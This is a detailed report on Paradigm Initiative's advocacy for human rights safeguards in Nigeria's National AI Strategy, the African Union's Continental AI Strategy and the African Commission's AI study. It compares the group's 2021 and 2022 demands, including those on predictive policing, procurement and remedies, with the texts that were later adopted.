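# Paradigm Initiative's work on the African Union's Continental AI Strategy and Nigeria's National AI Strategy

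## Paradigm Initiative and the three bodies it tried to influence

Paradigm Initiative (PIN) is a Nigerian-founded non-profit organisation that works on digital rights and digital inclusion across Africa. Digital rights are human rights, such as privacy and freedom of expression, as they apply online. Digital inclusion means giving people the access and skills they need to be online. Since 2021 PIN has also worked on artificial intelligence (AI), and has spent much of that effort trying to persuade three official bodies to include human rights safeguards in their texts on AI.

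Nigeria's communications ministry leads the country's National AI Strategy (NAIS). It released a draft in August 2024 and a revised version in September 2025. The African Union, which has 55 member states, endorsed a Continental AI Strategy in July 2024. Its human rights body, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, ordered a study of AI in 2021 and released a draft in 2025. Paradigm Initiative, a fairly small organisation, has spent years trying to influence these texts, although none of them is a law.

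### Origins, staff and money

PIN started out teaching computer skills. According to the African Leadership Institute's *Digital skills and citizens’ digital rights*, it grew from Ajegunle.org, a community project that Gbenga Sesan ran as one of the Institute's fellows in 2007. Ajegunle is a crowded, low-income part of Lagos. Sesan trained as an electronic and electrical engineer and had already led a digital skills project backed by Microsoft and the Lagos State Government, according to the Internet Governance Forum's profile *Mr. 'Gbenga Sesan*. He is still the executive director. Paradigm Initiative's *April 2024 Newsletter* gives the founding year as 2007, while the Mott Foundation, an American funder, gives 2008. Sesan said in remarks carried by YNaija that the organisation dropped "Nigeria" from the end of its name because its work was spreading to the rest of the continent.

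Paradigm Initiative (PIN) now has offices in Cameroon, Kenya, Nigeria, Senegal, Zambia and Zimbabwe. Its *2025 Annual Impact Report* (2026) names 22 staff, a small team for the amount of work it does. In 2025, besides its AI work, PIN trained 721 young people in twelve countries, ran eleven court cases and monitored elections for internet shutdowns. It seems to have stayed as active since. Business Hallmark's *Paradigm Initiative Engages Over 1,300 Stakeholders in Digital Rights Drive Across Africa* (2026) reports that more than 1,300 people in eleven countries attended PIN's trainings and policy meetings in the second quarter of 2026.

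Paradigm Initiative (PIN) declared AI a strategic priority only in 2025. It counts 61 research publications and policy outputs under AI for that year. That figure seems to include work on counter-terrorism and on business and human rights, so it is a poor measure of how much PIN wrote about AI.

Most of PIN's traceable funding is general rather than specific to AI. PIN relies mainly on programme grants and institutional funding, with some investment income from an endowment. The Ford Foundation's *General support and core support for institutional strengthening* records a grant of $3,015,000 for the whole organisation, running from July 2024 to June 2029. The Mott Foundation pays for research on digital rights and for PIN's annual conference. The African Leadership Institute also lists Google, which develops AI, among the funders. The clearest case of support specifically for AI work dates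 from 2021, when Global Partners Digital, a British group that works on human rights in internet policy, supported PIN's first policy brief on AI.

### How it works on AI

Paradigm Initiative divides its AI work into four lines. Research means finding gaps in how governments handle AI and recommending policies to fill them. Stakeholder coordination means bringing officials, companies and civil society groups together and filing submissions on draft strategies and rules. Capacity building means training journalists, lawyers, teachers and policymakers. Global advocacy means making submissions to United Nations bodies and the African Commission. The lines overlap a good deal in practice, since a single workshop can train officials, gather their views and provide material for a brief.

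PIN repeatedly uses a few instruments. The simplest is the policy brief, a short paper that sets out a problem and ends with recommendations, usually to a government. PIN published one on Nigeria in November 2021, *Towards A Rights-Respecting Artificial Intelligence Policy for Nigeria* (Effoduh, 2021). It followed this in October 2022 with another paper, *A Human Centric Artificial Intelligence Policy In Nigeria* (El-Usman, 2022), which twelve outside groups and individuals endorsed. Khadijah El-Usman, who wrote the second paper, had edited the first and still works for PIN.

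The *Digital Policy Digest* is a series of short assessments of individual laws and policies. The issue by Hannachi, Akoli and colleagues (2025) includes a review of Senegal's AI strategy by PIN's programmes officer for francophone Africa. PIN has also used the series to press Zimbabwe's government for more public involvement in AI policy.

Londa is PIN's annual country-by-country report on digital rights and inclusion. The 2023 edition covered 26 countries and the 2025 edition 27. The report's score index includes AI alongside criteria such as internet access, data protection and arbitrary arrest. Nigeria scored 36 out of 60 for 2024, which Tech Economy reported as "moderately compliant". The total score is a poor measure of AI policy alone, but it gives PIN a yearly occasion to raise the subject with each government.

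The two remaining instruments are meetings. The Digital Rights and Inclusion Forum is PIN's yearly conference, where AI is a regular sub-theme. The 2025 forum drew 623 people in person, from 65 countries, and participants urged PIN to devote more of the forum's programme to AI. The Digital Policy Engagement Series consists of smaller workshops, each aimed at policymakers in one country. PIN held the first in Abuja, Nigeria's capital, on 2–3 April 2024, and devoted it to a digital rights bill and the Cybercrimes Act. A later workshop in Abidjan led to a brief on Côte d'Ivoire's AI strategy.

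### Who decides what

The Federal Ministry of Communications, Innovation and Digital Economy, under minister Bosun Tijani, leads on AI in Nigeria. It sets policy and announces new institutions. In June 2026, for example, Tijani launched a vision for a National AI Trust, billed as the first institution of its kind in the world (Whitehead, 2026, *Nigeria Launches Vision for National AI Trust*).

The National Information Technology Development Agency (NITDA) sits below the ministry and carries out the policy, but its legal powers go further. Effoduh traces them to a 2007 Act that charges the agency with building a framework for, among other things, regulating information technology. NITDA used that Act to issue the Nigeria Data Protection Regulation, which gave the country data protection rules years before the National Assembly passed a Data Protection Act in 2023. It could in principle do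 something similar for AI. NITDA also issues advice to the public. On 5 October 2026 it warned Nigerians against sharing their national identity and bank verification numbers with AI platforms. allAfrica's *Nigeria's AI Ambitions Vs. the Regulatory Void* (2026) discusses this warning in an analysis of how little AI regulation Nigeria has.

The National Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics (NCAIR) is a unit of NITDA that the government opened in Abuja on 13 November 2020. Effoduh describes it as a digital laboratory for skills and innovation. PIN addressed its human rights paper to NCAIR because in 2022 NCAIR was the body trying to develop a national strategy. El-Usman named others the drafters should involve, including the National Human Rights Commission, the justice ministry, the National Security Adviser, the National Assembly's technology committees, and the Assembly itself,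 which is the only body that can pass a federal statute.

The ministry and NCAIR also deploy AI themselves. In May 2026 the federal government unveiled GovGuide Nigeria, a voice and text assistant for public services that Publica AI built with the ministry, NCAIR and Meta. allAfrica's *Nigeria Is Building an AI Economy* (2026) cites GovGuide in arguing that parts of the technology may be running before Nigeria has put together the policies to regulate it. Because the same offices are writing the safeguards and launching the products, an outside group has reason to want those safeguards written early.

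Drafts at the African Union pass through three organs. The African Union Commission, the secretariat in Addis Ababa, does the preparatory work. A specialised technical committee of the member states' communications ministers examines drafts in its field. The Executive Council, where foreign ministers normally sit, approves them on behalf of the governments. The African Union announced that the Council had endorsed the Continental AI Strategy at its session in Accra on 18–19 July 2024. PIN could write to any of these organs but had no vote in them.

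The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights is separate from the African Union Commission. It has eleven members and is based in Banjul, The Gambia. Biometric Update's *Comments wanted on study detailing rights impact of AI adoption in Africa* summarises its mandate as promoting and protecting human rights, interpreting the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights and dealing with complaints of violations. Its work on AI began when it ordered the study in Resolution 473, adopted at a virtual session on 19–25 February 2021. It released the draft for public comment on 8 April 2025, according to comments on the text by the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law, or ICNL (2025).

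### What the texts oblige anyone to do

A statute is legally binding, and people can sue under it. In *Araka v. Domino's*, one of PIN's own cases, Nigeria's Federal High Court treated privacy and data protection as enforceable rights and awarded a small sum, ₦3,000,000 (about $2,000), for a privacy claim.

No one could win such an award for a breach of the NAIS, because a national strategy is a statement of what a government intends to do. It can steer budgets and shape the regulations that an agency such as NITDA later writes, and officials may find it awkward to contradict. But a minister can revise it without a vote in the National Assembly, and it gives no legal claim to a citizen harmed by an AI system.

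Each member state decides for itself what to take from the Continental AI Strategy. Reporting its approval in *AU Executive Council approves Artificial Intelligence Strategy for Africa*, Arthur-Mensah described it as a source of guidelines. Turobov (2025), in *Strategic paradox*, reviewed 99 African Union policy documents and public statements from 2017 to 2024 and found that most were broader digital policies or communiques, with non-binding mandates and fragmented coordination on AI. Turobov argues that the African Union uses such texts to build political will and attract resources before the capacity to carry them out exists.

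A Commission resolution is harder to classify. It creates no duty of its own, and El-Usman lists Resolution 473 under "soft law guidance", next to the UN's principles on business and human rights and UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI. Soft law usually means official norms that guide states but cannot be enforced like a statute or treaty. Yet the Commission interprets the African Charter, a treaty that Nigeria made part of its domestic law in 1983. If the Commission says that the Charter's right to equality requires some check on automated decisions, a Nigerian lawyer can put that reading to a judge, though the judge need not accept it.

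PIN works on non-binding texts partly because legislation can take years. In 2022 El-Usman listed two bills for PIN's allies to follow. The Data Protection Bill became law the next year, but the Digital Rights and Freedoms Bill was still a draft in November 2025, when PIN and two partner organisations went through it with members of the National Assembly at a retreat in Lagos. Sesan applied the same reasoning in September 2025, at a meeting on a national action plan for digital rights. Salisu reported that the idea was to secure a plan endorsed by the National Human Rights Commission while Nigeria was still working towards a law.

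El-Usman argued that safeguards belong in the design of a national AI strategy and that civil society must be present when the government drafts it. Legislation tends to follow a strategy and use its terms, so a right missing from the strategy may be harder to add to a bill later. In its 2025 Londa findings, PIN counted only about 16 African countries with a national AI strategy and described the gap as a chance to influence the rest.

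Non-binding policy documents can also reinforce each other. PIN's brief on Côte d'Ivoire, for instance, asks the government to integrate the African Union's strategy into its own approach. Advocates who secure wording in a continental document can cite it when they lobby governments in Côte d'Ivoire or Nigeria.

Enforcement is the weak point of soft law. Turobov warns that frameworks without enforcement "can collapse into confusion", and a government can accept every recommendation in a strategy and then fund none of them. The case for soft law is strongest when someone is also pushing for a statute, as PIN has been. Paradigm Initiative's *Legislators’ Retreat on Strengthening Nigeria’s Digital Future through Rights-Based Legislation* (2026) records that participants agreed to consolidate the digital rights, technology and AI bills pending in both chambers for a joint review, though this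 agreement was also non-binding.

### Timeline, November 2020 to October 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 November 2020 | Nigeria opens NCAIR in Abuja. |
| 19–25 February 2021 | The African Commission adopts Resolution 473 at a virtual session. |
| November 2021 | PIN publishes its first policy brief on AI in Nigeria. |
| October 2022 | PIN addresses a second paper to NCAIR, with twelve endorsements. |
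| 2–3 April 2024 | PIN holds the first Digital Policy Engagement Series workshop, in Abuja. |
| 18–19 July 2024 | The African Union's Executive Council endorses the Continental AI Strategy in Accra. |
| August 2024 | Nigeria's ministry issues the draft NAIS. |
| During 2024 | PIN joins a regional group of experts reviewing the African Commission's draft study. |
| 8 April 2025 | The African Commission releases the draft study for public comment. |
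| September 2025 | The ministry publishes the revised NAIS. |
| 21–22 November 2025 | PIN and two partners hold the legislators' retreat in Lagos. |
| May 2026 | The federal government unveils GovGuide Nigeria. |
| June 2026 | Tijani launches the vision for a National AI Trust. |
| 5 October 2026 | NITDA warns Nigerians against sharing identity and bank verification numbers with AI platforms. |

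## What Paradigm Initiative asked for before Nigeria had a draft

PIN made its main demands on Nigerian AI policy in Effoduh's 2021 brief and El-Usman's 2022 paper, well before the ministry released a draft strategy. El-Usman borrowed from Effoduh, but their demands differ in important ways.

When Effoduh was writing, Nigeria had no national AI policy, only some scattered rules. Effoduh's *Stakeholder Mapping of Artificial Intelligence Actors in Nigeria* (2021), which PIN published two months before the brief, lists several. In May 2021 the securities regulator had issued rules for "robo-advisers", automated tools that recommend investments. A study for the telecoms regulator had proposed a class of licences for AI providers. NITDA's 2020 guidelines for public institutions went further, barring automated decision-making about a person unless a law of the National Assembly allowed it or the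 person consented.

### The 2021 brief

The brief calls Nigeria an AI "champion" and cites section 18(2) of the constitution, which directs the government to promote science and technology. Effoduh, now a law scholar at Toronto Metropolitan University in Canada, was not trying to slow AI down, but he argued that policy should protect rights from the start because AI can help or harm them when developers design it, companies sell it and people use it. Covid-19 had made this more pressing. Some judges were relying on speech-to-text transcription in Zoom hearings, and the aviation ministry had bought two robots to identify and screen passengers. Effoduh worried that this sudden reliance on digital tools had left Nigerians' data open to commercial exploitation and to use in spreading disinformation.

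To show that AI was already in use, Effoduh cites about 75 private organisations that were using, creating or adopting it. The number also appears in Effoduh's *Factsheet on Artificial Intelligence in Nigeria* (2021) and matches the list in the stakeholder mapping. Effoduh compiled that list mostly from the organisations' own websites, without verifying every claim, and did not present it as exhaustive. It includes several training schools and two public universities, although it is supposed to list private organisations. The figure is best read as a rough count of organisations that advertised some connection with AI.

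The brief ends with seven recommendations, lettered A to G. In Recommendation A, Effoduh asks the government to assess the country's needs, strengths and shortages first, so that the policy deals with whatever is holding AI back. Effoduh's example is infrastructure, since a lack of data centres makes it harder for Nigeria to compete with the big technology companies. Recommendation G is for large-scale retraining, because Nigeria had a median age of about 18 and 33% unemployment. The brief also suggests incentives for companies that retrain workers or stop short of automating a job completely.

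Recommendation B would align the policy with international standards, including the African Commission's Resolution 473. Effoduh also cites a September 2021 report by the UN human rights office, which called for a moratorium on AI that may seriously threaten human rights, such as real-time facial recognition in public spaces. Effoduh approves of the report but does not directly ask Nigeria to adopt the moratorium. Recommendation E would have the policy restate Nigerians' constitutional rights, including privacy, dignity, free expression and freedom from discrimination. It would also add the UN's principles on business and human rights, because companies build and run many of the systems.

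Recommendation D covers data. Effoduh considered NITDA's data protection regulation progressive but insufficient, and wanted a full statute, special protection for children's data and limits on what AI systems may infer about people. Effoduh also called for an independent data ombudsman, because the government was the largest processor of data in the country. NITDA, a government agency, was then acting as the data protection regulator.

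Recommendation F, on procurement, is the most practical of the seven. Effoduh wanted buyers to describe the problem, such as long queues at a passport office, and let suppliers propose solutions. A ministry that asks for a particular product has already chosen the technology, and perhaps the supplier. Effoduh also wanted systems to be interoperable, meaning that products from different suppliers can work together, and to come with open licensing terms. Both conditions guard against vendor lock-in, where a buyer stays with one supplier because switching would cost too much. Buyers should also define the public benefit, weigh the long-term risks and seek to transfer knowledge to Nigerians.

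The last demand under F is a human rights impact assessment of every AI system before its adoption in Nigeria. This would catch harm before anyone suffers it, but read literally, the demand covers email spam filters as well as police databases. Effoduh does not say who would do the assessments, how they would do them, or what would happen to a system that failed.

Effoduh supports the preference for local AI by claiming that Nigeria imports more than 90% of its software. One of the brief's two sources, Knowledge Commons Brasil's *Digital Colonialism & the Internet as a Tool of Cultural Hegemony*, gives 90% and traces the number to a 2012 UN trade report, so it was about nine years old when Effoduh used it. The Guardian Nigeria's *Foreign software dominant, take 77% of local market share* reports a lower estimate of 77%, which a business professor presented at a meeting on the telecoms sector.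 ITPulse (2022) reports that the head of Nigeria's technology acquisition office put imports at over 90% in July 2022, but that figure covered technologies of all kinds. Nigeria clearly depended heavily on foreign software, but none of these figures is specific to AI systems.

### Predictive policing, step by step

Recommendation C warns about AI in law enforcement, criminal justice, immigration and national security. Its main example is predictive policing, in which police use data to forecast where crimes will happen or who will be involved, and deploy officers accordingly. The data can include social media posts and communications as well as crime records.

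The problem starts with the records, which contain only the crimes police learn about. Suppose two districts have the same number of thefts, but officers patrol the first twice as heavily and record 40 thefts there and 20 in the second. A program trained on those records will rate the first district as twice as dangerous. Commanders then send more patrols there, officers record more thefts, and the next year's data seem to confirm the forecast. If most people in that district belong to one ethnic group, the system is biased against them, even if nobody entered ethnicity as a variable.

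Effoduh mentions systems that flag people as likely terrorists because of their travel history or religion. Even an accurate system would mostly flag innocent people. Suppose 100 travellers in a million are real threats, and the software catches 99 of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It will flag about 10,000 innocent travellers, roughly a hundred for every real threat. Effoduh argues that because AI predictions are only probabilities, they should not by themselves be grounds for reasonable suspicion.

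Effoduh argues that such profiling can undermine the presumption of innocence in section 36(5) of the constitution. Someone the software flags must in effect clear their name before anyone has accused them of a particular crime. I think the concern is sound, but the choice of section is open to challenge. Section 36(5) protects people charged with an offence, and a forecast affects people long before any charge. Section 35, on personal liberty, may fit better, because it makes reasonable suspicion one of the grounds for arrest. NITDA's rule on automated decisions would also have helped, but Effoduh mentions it only in a footnote.

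Effoduh recommends that police not use predictive tools as a substitute for community engagement, and that the government limit such systems or justify using them. This is less than a ban, and a police force could probably accept it. Four years later, *State of Internet Freedom in Africa 2025* (2025), by the Uganda-based digital rights group CIPESA, found that people were still exposed to predictive policing and facial recognition because Nigeria had no dedicated AI law.

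### The government's call for contributions

NITDA, rather than NCAIR, issued the public call for contributions. Umar (2022), in *NITDA Directed to Develop National Artificial Intelligence Policy*, announced on 11 August that Isa Ali Ibrahim, then communications minister, had told NITDA to write a national AI policy. The stated aims were to maximise AI's benefits, reduce its risks and deal with the complexities of using it in daily life.

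NITDA offered two online forms, one for suggestions and one for experts willing to volunteer. Its notice included no draft text to comment on, gave no closing date and did not mention human rights. The OECD's database of national AI policies lists the exercise as online feedback on policy design, also with no end date. Such an open invitation suited PIN, which had already published seven proposals.

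PIN was also in a dispute with NITDA at the time over a draft code for online platforms. The Nigeria chapter of Paradigm Initiative's *Londa* (2023) reports that NITDA issued the draft in June 2022. The code would have required platforms to remove unlawful content within 24 hours of a notice from an authorised government agency. PIN was among the groups that called for a review of it.

### The 2022 joint paper

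El-Usman's paper appeared in October 2022, two months after NITDA's call. El-Usman does not mention the online forms, so it is unclear whether PIN also submitted the paper through them.

The twelve endorsers gave the paper a broader base than the 2021 brief. They included the Nigeria Network of NGOs, the Internet Society's Nigerian chapter, the consultancy Tech Hive Advisory and several youth organisations. Judging by their names, most were development or youth groups without a particular focus on technology. That helped PIN present the paper as a civil society position, though it is little evidence of how closely each endorser had studied AI.

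El-Usman proposes seven principles, drawn from UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI:

- **Proportionality:** an AI system should do no more than a legitimate goal requires, and any harm should be proportionate to the gain.
- **Fairness and non-discrimination:** the benefits should reach everyone, including disadvantaged groups.
- **Safety and security:** operators should address risks to people and the environment throughout a system's life.
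- **Privacy and data protection:** operators should keep data secure and collect it only with consent.
- **Transparency:** operators should disclose which decisions they make with AI and any violations that may have resulted.
- **Human oversight:** people should monitor AI systems, and the public should have a part in this too.
- **Multi-stakeholder collaboration:** government, companies, civil society and affected groups should all take part in governing AI.

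El-Usman leaves out three of UNESCO's ten principles: sustainability, responsibility and accountability, and awareness and literacy. The last of these appears among the recommendations instead. The consent rule is stricter than the data protection bill that the government released the same month, which allowed organisations to process data on the ground of "legitimate interest" as well as consent. El-Usman supported the bill and does not discuss the difference.

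El-Usman first recommends research into Nigeria's needs and an assessment of each system's impact. El-Usman also asks for training in AI skills and ethics, adapted to Nigerian languages, and for a strategy that names the human rights instruments it relies on and comes with a guide to applying them. The recommendations call on the government to consult civil society and all the organisations PIN counts as AI users, now "at least 75", and to prepare an implementation plan alongside the strategy, perhaps with incentives to comply. They also call on everyone implementing the strategy to give people a way to report problems and obtain a remedy, through email addresses, online portals and assigned staff.

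### What changed between the two papers

The plan and the remedy channel are the clearest improvements. Effoduh focuses on what the policy should contain, while El-Usman also considers what happens after the government adopts it. This was worth considering, since Paradigm Initiative reported that earlier government policies on technology in agriculture and education had become redundant because nobody implemented them. Remedies were also weak. In 2020–2021, NITDA received 1,350 calls reporting data breaches, investigated 17 breaches and issued fines totalling ₦15 million.

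But the joint paper dropped the procurement proposals and the warnings about policing, immigration and national security. It does not mention predictive policing, and it mentions facial recognition only as a familiar use of AI. El-Usman names law enforcement agencies and the National Security Adviser as bodies to consult but suggests no limits on how they may use AI.

Effoduh wanted a human rights assessment before adoption, while El-Usman asked for impact assessments "on the deployment of these systems" to reduce safety and security risks. An agency could satisfy El-Usman's request after launching a system, and without considering discrimination or privacy. El-Usman may have meant the same thing as Effoduh, but a drafter working only from the 2022 paper would not have known that.

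Some of the demands are precise enough for an outsider to check against an official strategy:

| Demand | Source | Evidence that the government had met it |
|---|---|---|
| A human rights impact assessment before adoption | Effoduh | A stated duty, and published assessments |
| Interoperability and open licences | Effoduh | Conditions in procurement rules or contracts |
| No reasonable suspicion from an AI assessment alone | Effoduh | A rule in the strategy or in police guidance |
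| Named human rights instruments, with a guide | El-Usman | The names and the guide in the published text |
| An implementation plan alongside the strategy | El-Usman | A plan issued at the same time |
| A channel for complaints and remedy | El-Usman | A working contact point with assigned staff |

Much of the rest is too general to test. Both papers ask the government to respect Nigeria's democratic values and uphold algorithmic accountability, without saying who must account to whom. A ministry could meet such demands with a single paragraph of text. Even El-Usman's remedy channel has no deadline for replies and no body to hear appeals, so the government might technically provide one without ever replying to anyone.

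### How PIN judged the process

In its Londa chapter, published in April 2023, PIN called the government's attempt to establish a policy laudable and among the most progressive in Africa, but complained that NCAIR had not published the steps it would take to develop the strategy. The criticism was fair, because NITDA's public invitation for contributions did not explain who would read them or what would follow.

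Paradigm Initiative (PIN) suggested a national task force like Malta's, whose members came from different walks of life. Malta has about half a million people, so its model would need substantial changes to suit a federation of more than 200 million. PIN also wanted a working data protection regime, since AI depends on data. It formally recommended that the government conduct a needs assessment, map the stakeholders and consult them thoroughly. PIN had already published a stakeholder map in 2021.

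## Its critique of Nigeria's 2024 draft and what the 2025 strategy says

### How the ministry wrote the strategy

Work on the NAIS began in 2023, when the Federal Ministry of Communication, Innovation and Digital Economy announced in a white paper that it would ask leading AI researchers of Nigerian descent to help write the strategy. A workshop followed on 15–18 April 2024. More than 120 people from Nigeria and abroad took part, according to the resulting draft, the ministry's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2024* (2024). They formed eight working groups on subjects such as talent, infrastructure, ethics and regulation. Each group set goals, chose initiatives to meet them and drew up a roadmap with timelines and performance indicators.

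The ministry released the draft in August 2024 and invited comments by email. Public feedback, expert reviews and online meetings continued until January 2025, according to the OECD's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy (NAIS)* (2026), a database entry that Nigeria's contact point submitted and an OECD analyst updated. Ozibo (2025), in *Nigeria launches National AI Strategy to drive AI development and productivity*, reported that the dean of Lagos Business School described 12 goals and 34 initiatives at the strategy's launch in April 2025. The draft had 12 objectives and 32 numbered initiatives, so the structure had apparently changed little. The ministry published the revised text as a "living document" on 19 September 2025, according to the Digital Policy Alert database.

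There is no sign that PIN attended the workshop. The draft mentions PIN once, on a map of Nigeria's AI sector, as an example of a non-profit. NCAIR's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, the 2025 text, ends with a list of 151 contributors, none of them representing PIN. Jake Effoduh, who wrote PIN's 2021 brief, is listed, but under his law school in Canada. PIN may still have emailed comments, since the list may not include everyone who did.

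The list leans towards universities and technology companies. Huawei has seven entries, Meta and Microsoft have five each, and the non-profit Data Science Nigeria has nine, with one person counted twice. In 2022, El-Usman asked the drafters to involve the National Human Rights Commission, the justice ministry, the National Security Adviser and the National Assembly. None of the four is listed as an affiliation.

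### Goals, pillars and governance

The draft sets three broad goals: economic growth and competitiveness, social development and inclusion, and technological leadership. Of its five pillars for reaching them, the first three cover computing infrastructure, a network of companies and skilled people, and the use of AI in sectors such as farming and health. The last two cover ethics and governance. According to the OECD's entry, the 2025 text has the same goals and pillars and aims to give AI skills to 70% of Nigeria's workforce aged 16 to 35.

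Nine of the draft's 32 initiatives fall under the ethics and governance pillars. An AI Ethics Expert Group, with members from government, industry, academia and civil society, would guide a set of national ethical principles. The draft also proposes a separate framework for assessing the ethics of AI projects before deployment. An independent regulator would oversee compliance and rule on particular uses of AI.

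The ministry also proposed a national framework for managing safety and security risks. It recommended a model from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology with four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Roughly, an organisation makes someone responsible for AI risk, works out what could go wrong, measures how serious it is and then acts on it.

The ministry rated six risks to the strategy's success and classed only "ethical concerns" as extreme. It defined that risk as public distrust caused by problems such as bias and privacy violations, but someone wrongly refused a loan is harmed even if the public never hears of it. The ministry also suggested researching citizens' attitudes before settling Nigeria's approach to privacy. Such research could help officials design the rules, but the constitutional right to privacy does not depend on citizens' attitudes.

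### PIN's critique of the draft

Shorefunmi Bola-Saliu reviewed the draft for PIN in the *Digital Policy Digest*, No. 4 of 2024, the issue by Hannachi and colleagues. She considers Nigeria a leader on AI in Africa. She supports the strategy's aims but objects that it does too little for digital rights, particularly those of children, marginalised communities and people with disabilities. She identifies three gaps.

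The first is weak protection for vulnerable groups, which Bola-Saliu says also include women and older people. Her main example is deepfakes, realistic fake images or videos made with AI. An abuser no longer needs a real photograph to produce sexual images of a woman or child. Victims struggle to prove that the material is fake or to remove it from the internet, and it can damage their health, work and social lives. Bola-Saliu asks the government to draw on existing lessons and best practices, but does not say which.

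The second gap Bola-Saliu identifies is privacy. The ministry promised social development and inclusion without concrete measures to protect people's data. She argues that misuse of data may harm minors and marginalised communities most, and calls for strict data governance standards.

The third is algorithmic bias. A system trained on biased data can discriminate against minorities without anyone intending it. Bola-Saliu points out that the ministry planned to spread AI across the economy without clear guidelines for reducing bias, and warns that this could reinforce existing inequalities.

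Her main remedy is a set of privacy laws specific to AI, because she thinks the 2023 Data Protection Act has weaknesses, though she does not list them. These laws would protect vulnerable users through:

- robust ways of obtaining consent;
- strict standards for anonymising data;
- clear penalties for misusing personal data.

She also wants mandatory fairness audits, especially in sensitive sectors, and clearer frameworks for assessing risks and impacts.

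A fairness audit compares how a system treats different groups. Suppose a bank's software rejects 30% of creditworthy blind applicants and 10% of other creditworthy applicants. To find this disparity, an auditor has to know which applicants are blind, and strict anonymisation could remove that information. Bola-Saliu asks for both fairness audits and strict anonymisation without discussing this conflict.

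The critique is right that the draft lacks concrete measures, but in places it gives the draft too little credit. The ministry discussed bias several times, promised a study of AI's effects on vulnerable groups, and wanted its skills target to include women and people with disabilities. It offered nothing specific to protect children or older people, and it did not mention deepfakes. Bola-Saliu names disabled people as a group at risk but does not describe any harm particular to them or ask for accessible systems.

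She gives the draft too much credit for addressing "AI red lines", meaning uses that a government bans completely, because the draft does not ban any use of AI. She also counts protection from surveillance among digital rights, but none of the three gaps she identifies concerns surveillance. The article leaves out PIN's earlier demands on policing, procurement and complaints.

### The two texts against PIN's demands

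In the table below, a "specific commitment" is a promise of a named body, rule or document that an outsider could check for. A "general principle" is anything less specific. Numbers in brackets are section or initiative numbers in the draft. The 2025 column is based on three accounts of the strategy: the OECD's entry, Izuogu's *Making AI Accountable Data Protection Pathways In Nigeria's National AI Strategy* (2026), and Buza and Taha's *Nigeria's AI Governance Approach* (2026). A demand missing from all three may still be in the strategy.

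| PIN's demand | August 2024 draft | September 2025 text |
|---|---|---|
| Human rights impact assessment before adoption | Specific commitment, but to an ethics assessment (4.1.3) | Specific commitment to an ethics assessment framework, under the fourth pillar (OECD) |
| Limits on policing and security uses | Absent; an appendix warns of bias in security algorithms | No mention in the three accounts |
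| Complaints and remedy | General principle: the regulator would mediate disputes (5.1.2) | General principle: an independent regulator (OECD); Izuogu asks for appeal processes |
| Procurement conditions | Absent; interoperability appears only as a benefit of data standards (objective 3.2) | No mention in the three accounts |
| Named human rights instruments | General principle: "respect for human rights" (1.2.2); cites UNESCO's ethics recommendation (1.1.4.1) but no rights treaty | General principle: cites UNESCO's recommendation (Buza and Taha) |
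| Protection of vulnerable groups | General principle (1.2.2), with a specific commitment to study the effects on them (4.2.1) | General principle of inclusion; women to make up half of those trained (OECD) |
| Implementation plan | Absent: four headings with no text (1.5) | Specific in part: 34 implementation strategies (Buza and Taha) and a monitoring mechanism (OECD) |

The implementation plan is the clearest improvement. The draft's chapter on implementation had headings for governance, milestones, monitoring and funding, but the ministry had left all four sections blank, although the working groups had drawn up roadmaps in April. El-Usman had asked for a plan in 2022, but the ministry presumably knew without being asked that it had to fill in the blank sections.

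Data protection apparently improved much less. Izuogu, a lawyer who is on the list of contributors, found that the 2025 text supports the principles of the Data Protection Act but gives little detail on how they apply to AI. For example, before a hospital trained a model on old patient records, Izuogu would have it document whether the new use is compatible with the original one, considering what patients would reasonably expect, how sensitive the records are and how the new use could affect them. If the two uses were incompatible, the hospital would need a new legal basis to train on the records.

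Izuogu and Bola-Saliu disagree somewhat about consent. Bola-Saliu puts it first among her safeguards. Izuogu warns against making it the default and would let organisations rely on other legal grounds, such as legitimate interest, if they documented why their interest outweighed the effect on people. Izuogu's approach seems more practical for millions of old records, but it lets the organisation that wants the data make the first judgement.

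Other, binding rules now do some of what PIN wanted from the strategy. Buza and Taha report that the Data Protection Act gives people a right not to face decisions based solely on automated processing, and to safeguards that let them obtain human intervention and contest a decision. A directive in effect since September 2025 requires an impact assessment for high-risk processing, including profiling, and requires organisations to stop using AI tools whose risks they cannot adequately reduce. In finance, the central bank's 2025 standards for anti-money-laundering software require a yearly independent check of AI models, including for fairness and bias. This is close to Bola-Saliu's fairness audit, but applies to only one kind of software.

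Since February 2025, federal bodies have needed NITDA's approval to buy IT systems that use AI and cost ₦10 million or more. This lets NITDA question purchases before they are made, but the rule does not itself require open licences or a human rights assessment.

### Did PIN influence the text?

The ethics group, the regulator and the risk framework cannot have come from Bola-Saliu's article, because all three were already in the draft she reviewed. The article could only have influenced the revision. There may have been just enough time for that, since it appeared in the last Digest issue of 2024 and the ministry took feedback until January 2025. But Paradigm Initiative's page about its AI work lists no submission on the NAIS. None of the three accounts of the 2025 text mentions fairness audits or AI-specific privacy laws, her most distinctive demands.

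PIN's earlier papers had more time to circulate. Effoduh's demand for an assessment before adoption resembles the draft's ethics assessment before deployment, and Effoduh is on the list of contributors. This is the most plausible way PIN's ideas could have entered the strategy, but the evidence is weak. UNESCO, whose recommendation the ministry cites, also calls for ethical impact assessments, and Effoduh is listed as an academic. The draft's 72 references include several to consultancies such as PwC and McKinsey, but none to a PIN publication.

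PIN does claim influence on a different Nigerian document. It writes that its expertise on AI is "reflected in the White Paper adopted by" NITDA, but gives no title or date. The sentence comes straight after one about PIN's work on an Online Harms Protection Framework for Nigeria, so the white paper is probably about online harms. The ministry's 2023 white paper on recruiting researchers is less likely, because PIN attributes the document to NITDA. The passage does not mention the NAIS, so it is not evidence that PIN shaped the strategy.

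### Two years of implementation

NCAIR's *Two Years of Nigeria's National AI Strategy* (2026) gives the government's account of progress. It highlights six Nigerian language models, more than 6,000 hours of speech data, and ₦12 billion (about $8 million) for research clusters on the digital economy. NCAIR also counts at least 28 papers accepted at leading AI conferences.

Some of these achievements predate the strategy. NCAIR's compilation includes government support for 45 AI researchers and startups, but the ministry had already reported those grants in the August 2024 draft. It also includes a best-paper award that Data Science Nigeria won at a conference in Austria in May 2024, before the draft came out. The compilation is a better record of Nigerian AI activity in general than of the strategy's effects.

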